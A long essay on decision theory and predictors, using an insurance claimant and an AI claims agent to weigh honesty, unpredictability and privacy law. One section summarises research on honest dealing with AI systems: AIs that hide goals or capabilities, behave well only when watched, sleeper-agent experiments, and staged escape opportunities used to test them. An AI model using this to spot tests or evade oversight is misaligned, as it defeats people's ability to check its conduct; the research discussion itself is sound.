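MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. He tests FDT against it with a case called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs her $100, and taking Left sets off a bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left because it had simulated her and predicted that she would take Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT recommends Left because, if her decision procedure had selected Left, the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there, and she would have saved $100.

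Abram Demski, who works on theories of this family, replied that the recommendation isn't bizarre if she judges it by the probabilities that held before the prediction. A policy of taking Right always costs her $100, while a policy of taking Left carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. Left is the better policy unless she counts burning to death as worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. Demski thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should say how people come to be in it, and that a theory should do well across all the situations that process can produce.

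MacAskill had already objected to judging acts by earlier probabilities. If someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and liked hummus better, she should order hummus. Demski agreed, because the best policy judged by her earlier probabilities is to order whichever she turns out to prefer. A good policy usually uses new information this way, but in Bomb it doesn't, and they still disagree about that case. Another reader noticed that the story leaves out what the simulated chooser saw. If she saw an empty Left box, the real chooser, who sees a bomb, can take Right without giving up anything, and this follows from a theory like FDT.

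The claimant on the fast track also knows what each option will bring, so under Guaranteed Payoffs she should pad her claim. But much of Bomb's force comes from the size of the loss, and she loses only $300 by being honest. A reader who can't accept burning to death for the sake of a policy may find it much easier to accept losing $300.

MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when a familiar one doesn't. The two compute the same thing in different notation if the foreign sign means "positive", but different things if it means "negative". Whether a language model's account of a claimant's thinking counts as her own procedure could likewise depend on the reader's interpretation.

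### Becoming honest before the prediction

MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse two questions, which acts are right and which procedure is best to follow. In chess, for example, checkmate wins the game, but a player does better following rules of thumb, such as keeping her queen at home early on, than thinking only about checkmate. Their argument that parents would be glad to hear that their daughter follows FDT is about procedures, and he says the best procedure depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, her parents would hope she followed a different theory. A reader replying to a June 2026 essay, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, argues that such worlds are unfair tests because anyone can invent one that punishes any given theory. Schwarz notes that causal theorists can say the same about Newcomb's problem, where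 much of the payoff depends on a box whose contents the chooser can't affect.

MacAskill proposes applying CDT to everything, including people as well as acts. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. On this view, the claimant has a causal reason to become honest before the insurer studies her, though whether she can is a question about psychology. With the same $400 fast track and 75% accuracy, an honest person ends up on average $125 better off than a padder, so becoming honest is worth up to that much to her.

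In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz does not object to binding oneself to one-box before a prediction, but argues that someone who has done so makes no decision when the boxes arrive and is carrying out a plan, like an automaton.

Spohn goes further and argues that causal theorists should one-box even if nobody warned them. He starts from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money doesn't depend on drinking. At noon there will be no reason to drink, and people who foresee this have trouble forming the intention. Spohn replies that really deciding before midnight includes refusing to reconsider. Such a decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, so anyone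 who judges it by its effects, as CDT requires, will make it. He wouldn't apply this reasoning to a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, because there the decision doesn't cause the cancer.

He suggests that the chooser in Newcomb's problem may find on reflection that she was already committed to one-boxing, just as people turn out to have a settled view on whether polar bears live in Africa before anyone asks. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. His suggestion fits a claimant who resolved years ago not to pad claims, since that resolve shaped the messages the agent read and now shapes what she writes. It doesn't help someone who first considers whether to pad a claim while filling in the form.

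Schwarz doubts that unwarned people should bind themselves. He imagines Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would two-box in the original problem. Committed one-boxers do worse in this game, and without more information nobody can say which game they are more likely to face. A reader objected that people constantly give others power or trust after judging their character, whereas hardly anyone rewards bad character. This seems right for insurers, although a dishonest sales firm might use an AI to find applicants who would inflate a claim. Schwarz replied that such everyday cases involve people who care about integrity and reputation, and that this concern may explain their behavior without FDT.

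### Gauthier and the step from disposition to act

Decades before FDT, the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that acting on a good disposition is rational, and Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't mention him. Gauthier's *The Incompleat Egoist* presents morality as part of the theory of rational choice. According to MacIntosh's outline of the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to become a constrained maximizer, someone who deals morally with others of the same disposition, because this brings the most benefit a person can practically attain. Once she has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

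Parfit (2001) attacks the second step in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. The first step depends on people being translucent, so that others can partly see whether they mean to keep a promise. An AI that reads a customer's messages makes her more translucent, which strengthens the first step but not the second. Parfit imagines two people on an island, one of whom makes himself disposed to ignore all threats so that the other can't enslave him. In a lapse, the other threatens to blow them both up unless the threat-ignorer hands over a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that refusing would be rational. He later required that the person still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. Parfit then supposed that the disposition had once saved the man's life, so that even on the revised view it would be rational for him to keep the coconut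 and die.

Parfit thinks Gauthier would do better to say that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition worth having at the time of acting. But then the argument no longer covers promises that someone could break secretly. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but by the time they have to keep it, that benefit has passed, unless they are negotiating another. In later essays discussed in a review of his collection *Rational Deliberation*, Gauthier gave up maximizing as the standard for interactions. He argued that rational people choose outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, so cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma is simply rational.

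Other readers see this as only time inconsistency, the familiar problem that a plan can be best in advance but unattractive when the time comes to carry it out. A government gains by promising patents to firms that develop drugs, but once the drugs exist it would gain by letting anyone make them. The claimant's case fits this pattern even if her views about money and honesty stay the same, because she could influence what the agent would see in January but not in June. A July 2026 essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, offers a compromise based on this idea. It treats FDT as a theory of what people should have bound themselves to do, and urges them to commit now to acting as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act. Someone who does so pays the driver in the desert case while granting that paying is irrational. Causal theorists could accept much of this,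 since it doesn't change their account of which acts are rational.

### Three moments at which to be honest

The table compares the theories in the case of the claimant, with the $400 fast track, the $300 carpet and the agent that is right 75% of the time. The comparison assumes that the agent's forecast depends on her reasoning.

| When she decides | Follower of CDT | Follower of FDT |
|---|---|---|
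| Before the AI gathers its data | Becomes honest if the change costs less than $125 | Is honest |
| Between the forecast and the act | Pads the claim | Is honest |
| When today's act feeds later forecasts | Is honest if the lost trust would cost more than $300 | Is honest |

Before the AI gathers its data, both theories favor being an honest person, and they differ only in whether their followers need to change themselves first. For many people this period may already be over. The essay on commitment assumes that people's conduct before they commit doesn't matter, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough. An AI with ten years of someone's messages might be an exception. If its forecast rests on those messages, a change of character afterward can't influence it, and a follower of CDT has reason to change only to influence forecasts that use newer data.

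In repeated dealings, a follower of CDT considers how a lie will affect later predictions. Gallow's Chloe says she would rethink two-boxing if her choice in one round caused the prediction in the next. Suppose the insurer discovers invented items too late to recover the money, and its agent becomes 50 percentage points less likely to trust the claimant. If she would otherwise be honest, each later claim is worth $200 less to her. Padding still leaves her $100 better off if she has one more claim to make, but $100 worse off if she has two, so in that case she lists only what she lost.

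A follower of FDT counts those losses too. If the theories still disagree about a claim in the series, it is because the agent has already made its forecast for that claim and the later losses are too small to outweigh the carpet, so the disagreement always comes from the second row. It is clearest at the last claim, when she has no later forecast to influence. Whether the theories also disagree about earlier claims depends on how the agent makes its forecasts. If it uses her record, honesty on the second-to-last claim still gains her $200 or more on the last. But if it predicts that a follower of CDT will pad the last claim whatever her record, it will put her on the slow track for that claim, and she gains nothing by being honest on the one before.

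## The view that people should be honest with AI for other reasons

Even if the insurer's agent had chosen the claimant's track by tossing a coin, the claimant would still have reasons to leave out the carpet. The most obvious is that the insurer, and eventually its other customers, would pay for it. That reason doesn't depend on anything about the agent, and would apply equally if she were filling in a paper form. It is harder to say whether she owes the AI itself any honesty. Most writing on that question is about AI companies and researchers, who routinely lie to AI systems to test them.

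### Trade with an AI that has reason to doubt

Lukas Finnveden makes a practical case for honesty in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. He thinks people might accidentally build AI systems with ambitious goals that conflict with human goals, but could still make deals with them that benefit both sides. A company might offer an AI computing time, or money for causes it cares about, if it reveals its real goals, stops hiding how capable it is, or helps make other AI systems safer. Often the AI would have to do its part before it received anything, like the first player in what economists call a trust game.

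The AI would have good reasons to refuse, and Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a rough research note that builds on Finnveden's proposal, lists several. Developers test AI systems in large numbers of invented situations. An AI often can't tell whether it is talking to its developer or to a customer posing as one. No law forbids defrauding it, and its developer has selected, in one way or another, everything it has read. So an AI that predicts customers very well may still know little about its own situation.

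Suppose an AI would lose something worth 1 to it by revealing its goals, and the promised payment is worth 5. If a share q of such offers are real, accepting one is worth 5q − 1 on average, so the AI should accept only if more than one in five are real. If researchers make nine fake offers for every real one, it should refuse them all. A company that meant to pay then loses the deal because researchers made fake offers.

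Finnveden's main remedy is for developers to stop making fake offers. They could still lie to AI systems, but not about deals or in situations that an AI could easily mistake for deals. He and Forethought also favor a marker, a fixed piece of text that developers would use only when they are telling the truth and badly need the AI to believe it. Forethought adds that an AI shouldn't normally take the marker's absence as a sign of deception.

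This argument requires the AI to forecast whether the company will pay, but it can do that from the company's record and public commitments, without modelling anyone's reasoning. A company that keeps its promises this year creates evidence that AI systems can use next year, so a follower of CDT can accept the whole argument. For this to work, someone has to check whether the company kept its earlier promises, and the AI has to be able to learn the result.

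Finnveden judges some past experiments by this standard. He would not repeat one from a paper on "sleeper agents" (models with hidden harmful behavior), because the researchers put the model in a situation much like a deal and did nothing for it when it confessed. He thinks Ryan Greenblatt set a better precedent by offering Anthropic's model Claude a deal to reveal that it disagreed with its training, and then keeping the main promises. But the prompt in that experiment contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models, though a staff member explained the real situation when Claude asked for more information.

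### Tests that need false scenarios

Finnveden and Forethought both think developers will need to tell AIs some falsehoods. An AI might behave well only while it believes that someone is watching, and developers can test for this by giving it what looks like a real chance to escape control. Developers may also want to mislead it about the safeguards around it, or to train it on false instructions for making weapons so that criminals can't get true ones from it.

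Finnveden thinks these falsehoods do little damage to honest negotiation because they are easy to tell apart from it. A developer could also warn the AI that some of what it sees on these subjects is false, without saying which parts. With that warning, he would no longer call the falsehoods deception. He expects they would keep most of their benefit, since an AI that can't tell a real chance to escape from a staged one has to be careful with both.

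He finds it harder to accommodate experiments that put an AI in strange situations to learn how it generalizes from its training, for example by making it believe that it is human. If researchers may invent any situation, they may also invent any offer they make to the AI. Forethought points out that the problem extends to honesty policies. Researchers might invent a company that makes the strongest possible promises of honesty and then breaks them. An AI that knew about such experiments could wonder whether the policy it remembers is real or was invented for another experiment.

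If researchers never offer fake deals, they learn less about how AI systems respond to deals. Finnveden thinks the loss is small, because researchers can still use every trick they have when they stage opportunities for an AI to seize power. If those tests reveal nothing, either the AI is safe or the tricks don't work well. If the tricks don't work well, honest deals are more useful as an independent approach than the same tricks would be in a new setting. This seems right as long as an AI that would betray people in a deal would also betray them in one of the other tests.

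Some models have to withstand every plausible input, including false offers. Finnveden and Forethought would let developers test such a model on false offers if the developers have taught it to expect them, but then they can't bargain with it credibly. Finnveden guesses that few models will need both this testing and credible deals. He is also not optimistic that deals would help much against an AI that is very likely to succeed in taking over, since no company could offer it anything comparable to what it would gain by doing so.

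Forethought has another reason to keep the promise narrow. A company that promises more honesty than it can manage will break the promise and damage the trust it wants to build. But if it promises too little, employees may treat everything outside the promise as permission to lie. The draft makes firm commitments about a few situations and adds a general statement of goodwill about the rest. So the argument from trade mainly supports honesty in situations that both sides can recognize. It places little obligation on an insurance customer, because Finnveden wants companies to teach their models that users aren't always trustworthy.

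### Deceiving an AI that has interests

In an interview for Thought Economics' *Making AI Safe*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that how people treat an AI would matter for the AI's own sake if it could suffer. More tentatively, he thinks it might also matter if the AI wasn't conscious but had long-term goals, saw itself as lasting through time, and could reason and form reciprocal relationships with people. He thinks it is unclear whether current systems meet either condition. Long-term goals seem more relevant to lying than suffering is, because a lie can make an agent work against its own plans without hurting it.

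In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, whose claims are all tentative, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) list deception among the common features of AI training that would make it extremely unethical to treat humans the same way. They also propose that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if the AI is able to consent. An AI that agrees on the basis of lies about the work has not given informed consent.

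*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that a duty to be honest with AI conflicts directly with safety testing. The paper imagines a company, OpenMind, and its AI, Emma, who is as capable of self-awareness as a human. Emma could behave well in the laboratory just to get out and pursue her real goals. OpenMind therefore has reason to test her by making her believe she has already left, and because she is so sophisticated, it has to deceive her on a massive scale to keep her fooled. The paper argues that people can object to this without thinking all lies are wrong, because the deception is so extensive and isn't mainly for Emma's benefit.

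Finnveden thinks such tests can be acceptable if the company otherwise tries to treat its AI systems well, for instance by offering them honest negotiations and compensation. He suggests telling some copies of the AI about the tests and letting them object. The tests would then be more like break-ins that an employer stages with a security guard's prior consent. But he concedes that a copy may not feel represented by another copy with a very different prompt. Emma may never have agreed to anything, and a copy's agreement is a weak substitute for her own.

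A stricter account of honesty would exclude many AI systems. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) holds that an act is honest towards someone insofar as it gives them objective reasons to trust the person acting to cooperate in their shared activity. Because the paper distinguishes trust from mere reliance, it applies honesty only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons. The paper is mainly about whether AI systems are honest, but the same limit may apply when an AI system is the one being lied to. A customer who enters a false postcode into a pricing formula would then be dishonest towards the firm, but not towards the formula.

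The moral argument doesn't depend on the AI predicting or checking anything. If Emma can be a victim of deception, a lie wrongs her even if she never suspects or discovers it. The argument also applies outside marked situations, although it is stronger when more is at stake for the AI. Finnveden's example of an egregious case is someone who earnestly begs an AI to trust in the goodness of people's hearts and then immediately betrays it. By contrast, the claims agent probably loses nothing when a customer claims for a carpet that never existed, even if the agent has interests. The argument's main weakness is that nobody knows which systems it covers.

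### What a later AI could find out

The strictest version of the claimant's case assumed that nobody would ever check her claim. People who keep digital records can't be sure of that, because a future AI may be able to reconstruct what they said and whether it was true. Bostrom and Shulman write that if later civilizations consist largely of advanced digital minds, how people treated the precursors of those minds may weigh heavily in posterity's "assessment of our moral righteousness". They think people have both moral and prudential reasons to take this into account. They are discussing treatment in general, but they count deception among the troubling features of AI training, so their point plausibly extends to honesty.

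Finnveden expects people eventually to have millions of superintelligent AI systems on their side that can help investigate the past. He therefore argues that AI companies should promise to compensate any AI that harms its own interests by helping people, especially one they had deceived. An AI that cares about the longer run could then help even when nobody notices at the time. If the records are incomplete, investigators could rerun the old AI in realistic situations to see what it would have decided. Bostrom and Shulman also want developers to store enough information to reconstruct their most advanced systems, so that later generations could revive them and give them better lives. They suggest spending around 0.1% of the budget on storage might be reasonable.

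People are harder to investigate in this way because nobody has saved a copy of the claimant to run again. A later AI could check her records for the carpet without predicting anything. But if it had to model her to work out whether she was lying, the argument would depend on modelling people, though not on predicting their actions in advance.

Being found out also has to matter to her. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that a later system will expose the lie, exposure would have to cost her more than $6,000 to outweigh a gain of $300. A powerful AI might learn exactly who lied to its predecessors and not care. Bostrom and Shulman speak of a moral verdict, which is not the same as a reward or a punishment. The argument is strongest for companies that expect to keep dealing with AI systems and for people who care what posterity thinks of them.

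Nobody knows which conversations will survive, so the prospect of later discovery gives people a reason to be honest wherever they leave records, with or without a special marker. But this is a weaker reason to avoid false scenarios in safety tests than it may seem, because an investigator who can uncover a false scenario can probably also find out why the researchers used it, and whether they later told the AI or made up for any harm.

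### If the AI cannot tell who is honest

An honest company and a dishonest one can send an AI exactly the same offer. If the AI has only that one message and no way to verify it, honesty gains the honest company nothing. The AI can only go by the share of such offers that are real, as in the example where it refused all of them because nine in ten were fake.

But the AI doesn't need proof to change its mind. If it finds evidence that is three times as likely to accompany a real offer as a fake one, the chance that the offer is real rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 4, which is enough for it to accept. Forethought hopes that years of public discussion of a company's honesty policy could supply such evidence. An AI would see the discussion in its training data or online, and might judge that so many ordinary arguments between strangers would be hard to fake. Forethought grants that a developer could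 still fake them. Digital signatures don't yet solve the problem either, because Finnveden knows of no way for a language model to check one without external tools, which a developer could tamper with.

Compensation makes it less important for the AI to tell real offers from fake ones. Even if nine in ten offers are fake, the AI should accept if it thinks there is more than a 56% chance that the company will later compensate it for its loss whenever an offer was fake. The AI still has to believe that promise, but it can assess one general promise, made publicly by a company with a reputation to protect, instead of a new claim in every conversation.

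None of this helps one honest person much if she is among many liars. If 1,000 people make offers to an AI and it can't tell them apart, one more honest person raises the share of real offers by a tenth of a percentage point, and everyone else benefits as much as she does. A company is better placed because it can set rules for its whole staff and keep outsiders from using its marker. The objection also doesn't affect the moral argument. A person can wrong someone by lying even if he had no reason to believe her, and an AI is, if anything, easier to exploit when it can't check what its developer tells it.

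## The view that people should stay hard to predict

When the insurer's agent correctly forecasts that the claimant will be truthful, both sides gain. Some other forecasts help only the predictor. A shop that can forecast the most a customer would pay gains at her expense, and so does a burglar who can forecast when she will be out. People who want to stay hard to predict usually have cases like these in mind. They needn't recommend lying, because a claimant can fill in every form truthfully and still refuse to let an AI read ten years of her messages.

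### Matching pennies against a predictor

Matching pennies is the simplest game of pure conflict. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) describes a version in which Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Alice wins Bob's penny if the sides match, and Bob wins hers if they differ.

Suppose Alice is an AI system that forecasts Bob's choice and plays the side it expects from him. If it is right 70% of the time, Bob loses a penny in seven rounds out of ten and wins one in the other three, so he loses an average of 0.4 pennies per round. If its accuracy is a, he loses an average of 2a − 1 pennies per round. If he tosses a fair coin and shows whatever comes up, the AI is right half the time however well it models him, and he breaks even on average.

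Flipping a coin would be a bad idea in Newcomb's problem, because Nozick's Being leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random. The Being rewards people for predictably taking only the opaque box, whereas Bob's opponent takes his money whenever it predicts him correctly.

### How well people randomize

Bob needs a real coin because most people are poor at imitating one. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, observe that people who try to behave randomly are typically too predictable. Many have the wrong idea of what randomness looks like. *The role of the working memory storage component in a random-like series* describes experiments in which people thought coin-toss sequences looked more random if they switched between heads and tails 60–70% of the time than if they switched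 half the time. If Bob switched 65% of the time, an opponent who always bet on a switch would win 0.3 of the stake per round on average, without knowing anything else about him.

Measured losses are about that size. *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models* (2020) analyzed sequences from people told to randomize and predicted their choices with an average accuracy of about 64%. At that accuracy, they would lose 0.28 of the stake per round. Showing people their running gains and losses against the computer made no clear difference. For a handful of participants, no model did better than a coin toss. In *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019), an algorithm that kept updating its model of the player beat 27 of 30 volunteers at a game that Claude Shannon had used for his "mind-reading machine" in 1953.

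Other experiments are more encouraging. *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity* found that people's choices in rock-paper-scissors could be statistically indistinguishable from the output of a computer's random-number generator. But warning people that the computer was using their past choices against them didn't make them any more random, and the improvement did not carry over outside the game. That failure probably matters most in ordinary life, where people seldom know that they are in a contest with a predictor. *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* also reports play that looked random, but at the level of the group, where one person's habits can cancel out another's, so a predictor facing one person can still use that person's habits.

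General-purpose AI systems are also good at this kind of game. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that leading language models win more often than people do at repeated rock-paper-scissors against bots, apparently because they track the opponent's strategy in a more sophisticated way. Because the opponents were bots, the result doesn't show how accurately the models would predict a person like Bob.

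### What a coin can and can't do

If a player chooses her moves by flipping a coin, Bob's skill at predicting her doesn't help him. Pavlovic and colleagues point out that a player can easily randomize her own moves, but recognizing that an opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard. A player who randomizes can't exploit her opponent's patterns, but a person who can't predict the AI anyway loses very little.

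Someone who randomizes to stay unpredictable has to choose odds that suit the stakes. Suppose a jeweller drives home with her stock by one of two roads, and thieves with a good forecasting system wait on one of them. On the lonely road they would take $3,000 worth of stones, but on the busy road they would have time to take only $1,000 worth. If she always uses the busy road, they wait there and she loses $1,000 per trip. If she tosses a coin, they wait on the lonely road and she loses $1,500 on average. She does best to toss two coins and take the lonely road only if both land heads, which limits her average loss to $750 wherever the thieves wait. She also has to hide the result until she sets off, and follow it. If she tosses again whenever she dislikes the result, the thieves can again predict her route from her preferences.

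Deciding by coin flip makes a person harder to predict, but it is less useful when one option is better for her. A patient who fills her prescription only when a coin lands heads goes without her medicine half the time. For most everyday choices, staying hard to predict therefore means keeping data away from the predictor.

### Room to change one's mind

People also have non-financial reasons to keep data private. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, quotes the legal scholar Jeffrey Rosen, who thinks privacy protects people from being "objectified and simplified and judged out of context". Suppose the claimant asks the insurer's agent which items it checks. She may be planning to claim for a carpet she never owned, she may just be curious, or she may be tempted for an evening and then decide against it. If the agent puts her on the slow track because she asked, it has acted before she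 has decided whether to lie, and being honest afterwards won't keep her off it. An agent with 75% accuracy puts one in four honest claimants on the slow track.

People who know that an AI system uses their questions to predict their behavior also have a reason to stop asking questions that look bad. A person may draft a furious resignation letter and never send it, or read for months about a religion she doesn't join. She learns what she wants partly by trying things out, which becomes risky if an employer or insurer treats each attempt as a sign of what she will do next.

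One reply is that a forecast based on someone's past claims does judge her by what she has done. This seems right, so the objection is strongest against forecasts based on private thoughts and drafts, and weaker against those based on a record of conduct. Another reply is that privacy protects cheats at other people's expense. As Peppet presents the critics' argument, a bad driver has no right to hide his driving and let safe drivers pay for it. Cohen (2013), a law professor, complains that privacy loses whenever people weigh it against security, efficiency or enterprise, and that talk of balancing harms to privacy against the gains has little emotional force.

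### How silence becomes evidence

If the claimant keeps her messages to herself, the agent can't tell her from a cheat, and she may lose a fast track she could have earned. Honest people therefore gain by letting others inspect them. But as more of them do so, the people who stay silent look more and more as if they have something to hide. Economists call this unravelling. Peppet traces it to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who worked it out independently in 1981 papers on sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

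The standard example is a sealed crate that holds up to 100 oranges. The buyer can count them after delivery, and the seller faces stiff penalties for lying but may say nothing. A seller with 100 oranges says so, because a silent seller can't get the full price. Buyers then assume that a silent seller has fewer than 100, so a seller with 99 discloses the number too, and so on down to the seller with one.

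The same thing can happen with honesty. Suppose an insurer has five customers who pad their claims by $0, $100, $200, $300 and $400 a year. It knows the amounts but not which customer pads by which amount, so it adds the average, $200, to each premium. It then offers to charge customers only for their own padding if they let its AI read their messages. Assume the AI's forecasts are exact and reading the messages costs nobody anything.

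| Padding by customers who are still silent | Surcharge for silence | Who gains by opening up |
|---|---|---|
| $0, $100, $200, $300, $400 | $200 | The $0 and $100 customers |
| $200, $300, $400 | $300 | The $200 customer |
| $300, $400 | $350 | The $300 customer |
| $400 | $400 | Nobody |

By the end, the insurer knows exactly how much the last customer pads without having read a word she wrote.

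Now suppose each customer would pay up to $120 to keep her messages private. The $0 customer still shares hers, which raises the surcharge for the other four to $250. The $100 customer can then save $150 by sharing her messages, so she does, and the surcharge rises to $300. The $200 customer would save only $100, so she keeps hers private and the process stops.

Of the five, only the $0 customer is better off than before the offer. The $100 customer agreed freely, but she now loses $220 in money and privacy, up from $200. The other three each pay $100 more. The insurer still collects $1,000 in surcharges, so the group has given up $240 worth of privacy and saved no money. Losing that privacy could be worthwhile if inspection made people pad less. Peppet quotes a driver whose insurer monitors his car: "Since I know I'm being watched, I'm on my best behavior."

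### Why one person's refusal is not enough

The $100 customer could refuse on principle, which would keep the surcharge at $250. This would cost her $30 and save each of the other three silent customers $50, but she has no financial reason to help them. If all five promised each other to stay silent, the $0 customer would gain $80 by breaking the promise, and the insurer would gladly help her. A rule that stops the insurer from using the messages removes this temptation for everyone.

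Giving people more control over their data doesn't solve the problem. Peppet argues that control makes unravelling possible, because others can press a person to disclose her records only if she controls access to them. An executive at a company installing iris scanners in León, Mexico, expected everybody to join eventually, since opting out "puts more of a flag on you".

The process sometimes stops early. Before a US law required nutrition labels, makers of fattier salad dressings left them off, and shoppers couldn't tell how fatty an unlabelled dressing was. Some women and African American students withhold respectable SAT scores from colleges, possibly because they share the view that the test is unfair. Peppet doubts that such limits will protect privacy much, because insurers and employers know how to interpret silence. Inaccurate forecasts may not protect it either. If the claims agent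 puts every silent claimant on the slow track and judges the others correctly 75% of the time, even a dishonest claimant will open her messages to the agent for a 25% chance of the fast track.

Peppet compares three kinds of legal rule:

- "Don't ask" rules forbid the question, but people with good news volunteer it. One of his students was frustrated that a classmate was telling interviewers she didn't want children in the next five years, which put pressure on the other women to say the same.
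- "Don't tell" rules forbid the answer. US banks may not publicize the results of their official examinations, but a similar ban on what individuals say about themselves would conflict with free speech.
- "Don't use" rules forbid acting on the information, however it came out. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 does this for insurers and genetic data.

He thinks "don't use" rules work best, though they are hard to pass because they override the wishes of people who would gain by disclosing. Congress, for example, considered the genetic law for over a decade.

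### Laws that limit predicting people

These laws restrict who may gather or act on a forecast, but leave people as easy to predict as before. That can be enough to protect people, since Bob loses at matching pennies only if his opponent plays the side it expects him to play.

The US *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* combines a "don't ask" rule with a "don't use" rule. Private employers may not require, request or suggest a lie-detector test, or punish anyone for refusing one. They also may not use or accept test results. The ban on accepting results blocks unravelling, because an honest applicant gains nothing by bringing in a favorable result, and an employer learns nothing from other applicants' silence. Workers can't sign these rights away, except when settling a dispute that has already begun. Government employers are exempt, and the U.S. Code lists further exemptions, including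 limited ones for ongoing investigations and security firms. The law covers polygraphs, voice stress analyzers and "any other similar device" for judging honesty. It is less clear whether it covers software that forecasts honesty from an applicant's emails.

The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of prediction and classes others as high-risk, which means they are legal but must meet extra requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules that cover lie detectors and crime prediction.

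| Use of AI | Status | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
| Police predictions of reoffending that also rest on verifiable facts | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Lie detection by police or border authorities | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |

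Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban on inferring emotions, both in Recital 44. The first is serious doubt about the science, because people show emotions differently across cultures and situations. The second is the imbalance of power at work and in education (the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces this part of the recital). Better technology could resolve the doubts about the science, but it would make the imbalance of power worse.

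The law firm Freshfields says the ban on crime prediction aims to ensure that people are judged on their actual behavior. The ban is narrow, however. In *Law Enforcement*, the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk says police may use a score that helps them estimate whether a detained young person will reoffend, because the detention rests on verifiable facts. It classes the score as high-risk, which means it is permitted, and does the same for a system that monitors people's online posts and flags possible extremists. Lie detectors that read a suspect's facial micro-expressions or pupils during questioning are also high-risk, so the EU permits police to use a kind of machine that most private employers in the United States may not.

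The ban on inferring emotions does not cover an insurer's claims agent, since the insurer's customers are neither at work nor in education. Padding a claim is fraud, but the insurer could argue that the ban on predicting crime does not apply because its forecast also rests on verifiable facts, such as the customer's past claims.

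## How well AI systems predict individual people

An insurer's agent that is right about 75% of claimants gives them a much stronger reason to be honest than one that is right about 55%. To estimate how accurate such an agent would be today, researchers have mostly used digital twins, AI models that receive one person's data and answer new questions as that person would.

### Twins built from over 500 answers

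*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies run at Columbia University, with outcomes registered in advance. The 1,784 participants had already answered over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. The researchers gave each person's answers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had it take part in the new studies as that person's "digital twin". They compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article on social media or to apply for a particular job.

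| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without any AI | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is one minus their average error, measured as a share of the scale's length, so it doesn't mean they were right three times in four. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is wrong but scores 0.833. Random answers do so well because wrong answers earn partial credit. If people's real answers are spread evenly over the seven points, random guesses score about 0.62, and a forecaster who says 4 every time scores 0.71. Twins given hundreds of extra answers scored only 0.002 higher than those given demographics alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

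The correlation instead measures whether the twins can predict who will give higher answers than others. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins given only the demographics might predict 3 for both. Twins given the full data might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by a point, but the second pair puts the two people in the right order. The full data did improve the correlation, but only to about 0.2, which the researchers compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

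Peng and colleagues got their best correlation, 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, even though they also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is well behind today's strongest models. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran models including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 on 17 earlier tasks from the same group of participants, and most of the correlations were below 0.30.

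The data may limit the twins' accuracy more than the models do. Peng and colleagues trained an ordinary statistical model on data the twins didn't have, up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Its correlation still stayed below 0.29. Perhaps 500 questionnaire answers contain little information about whether someone will share a particular article.

### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth to a predictor

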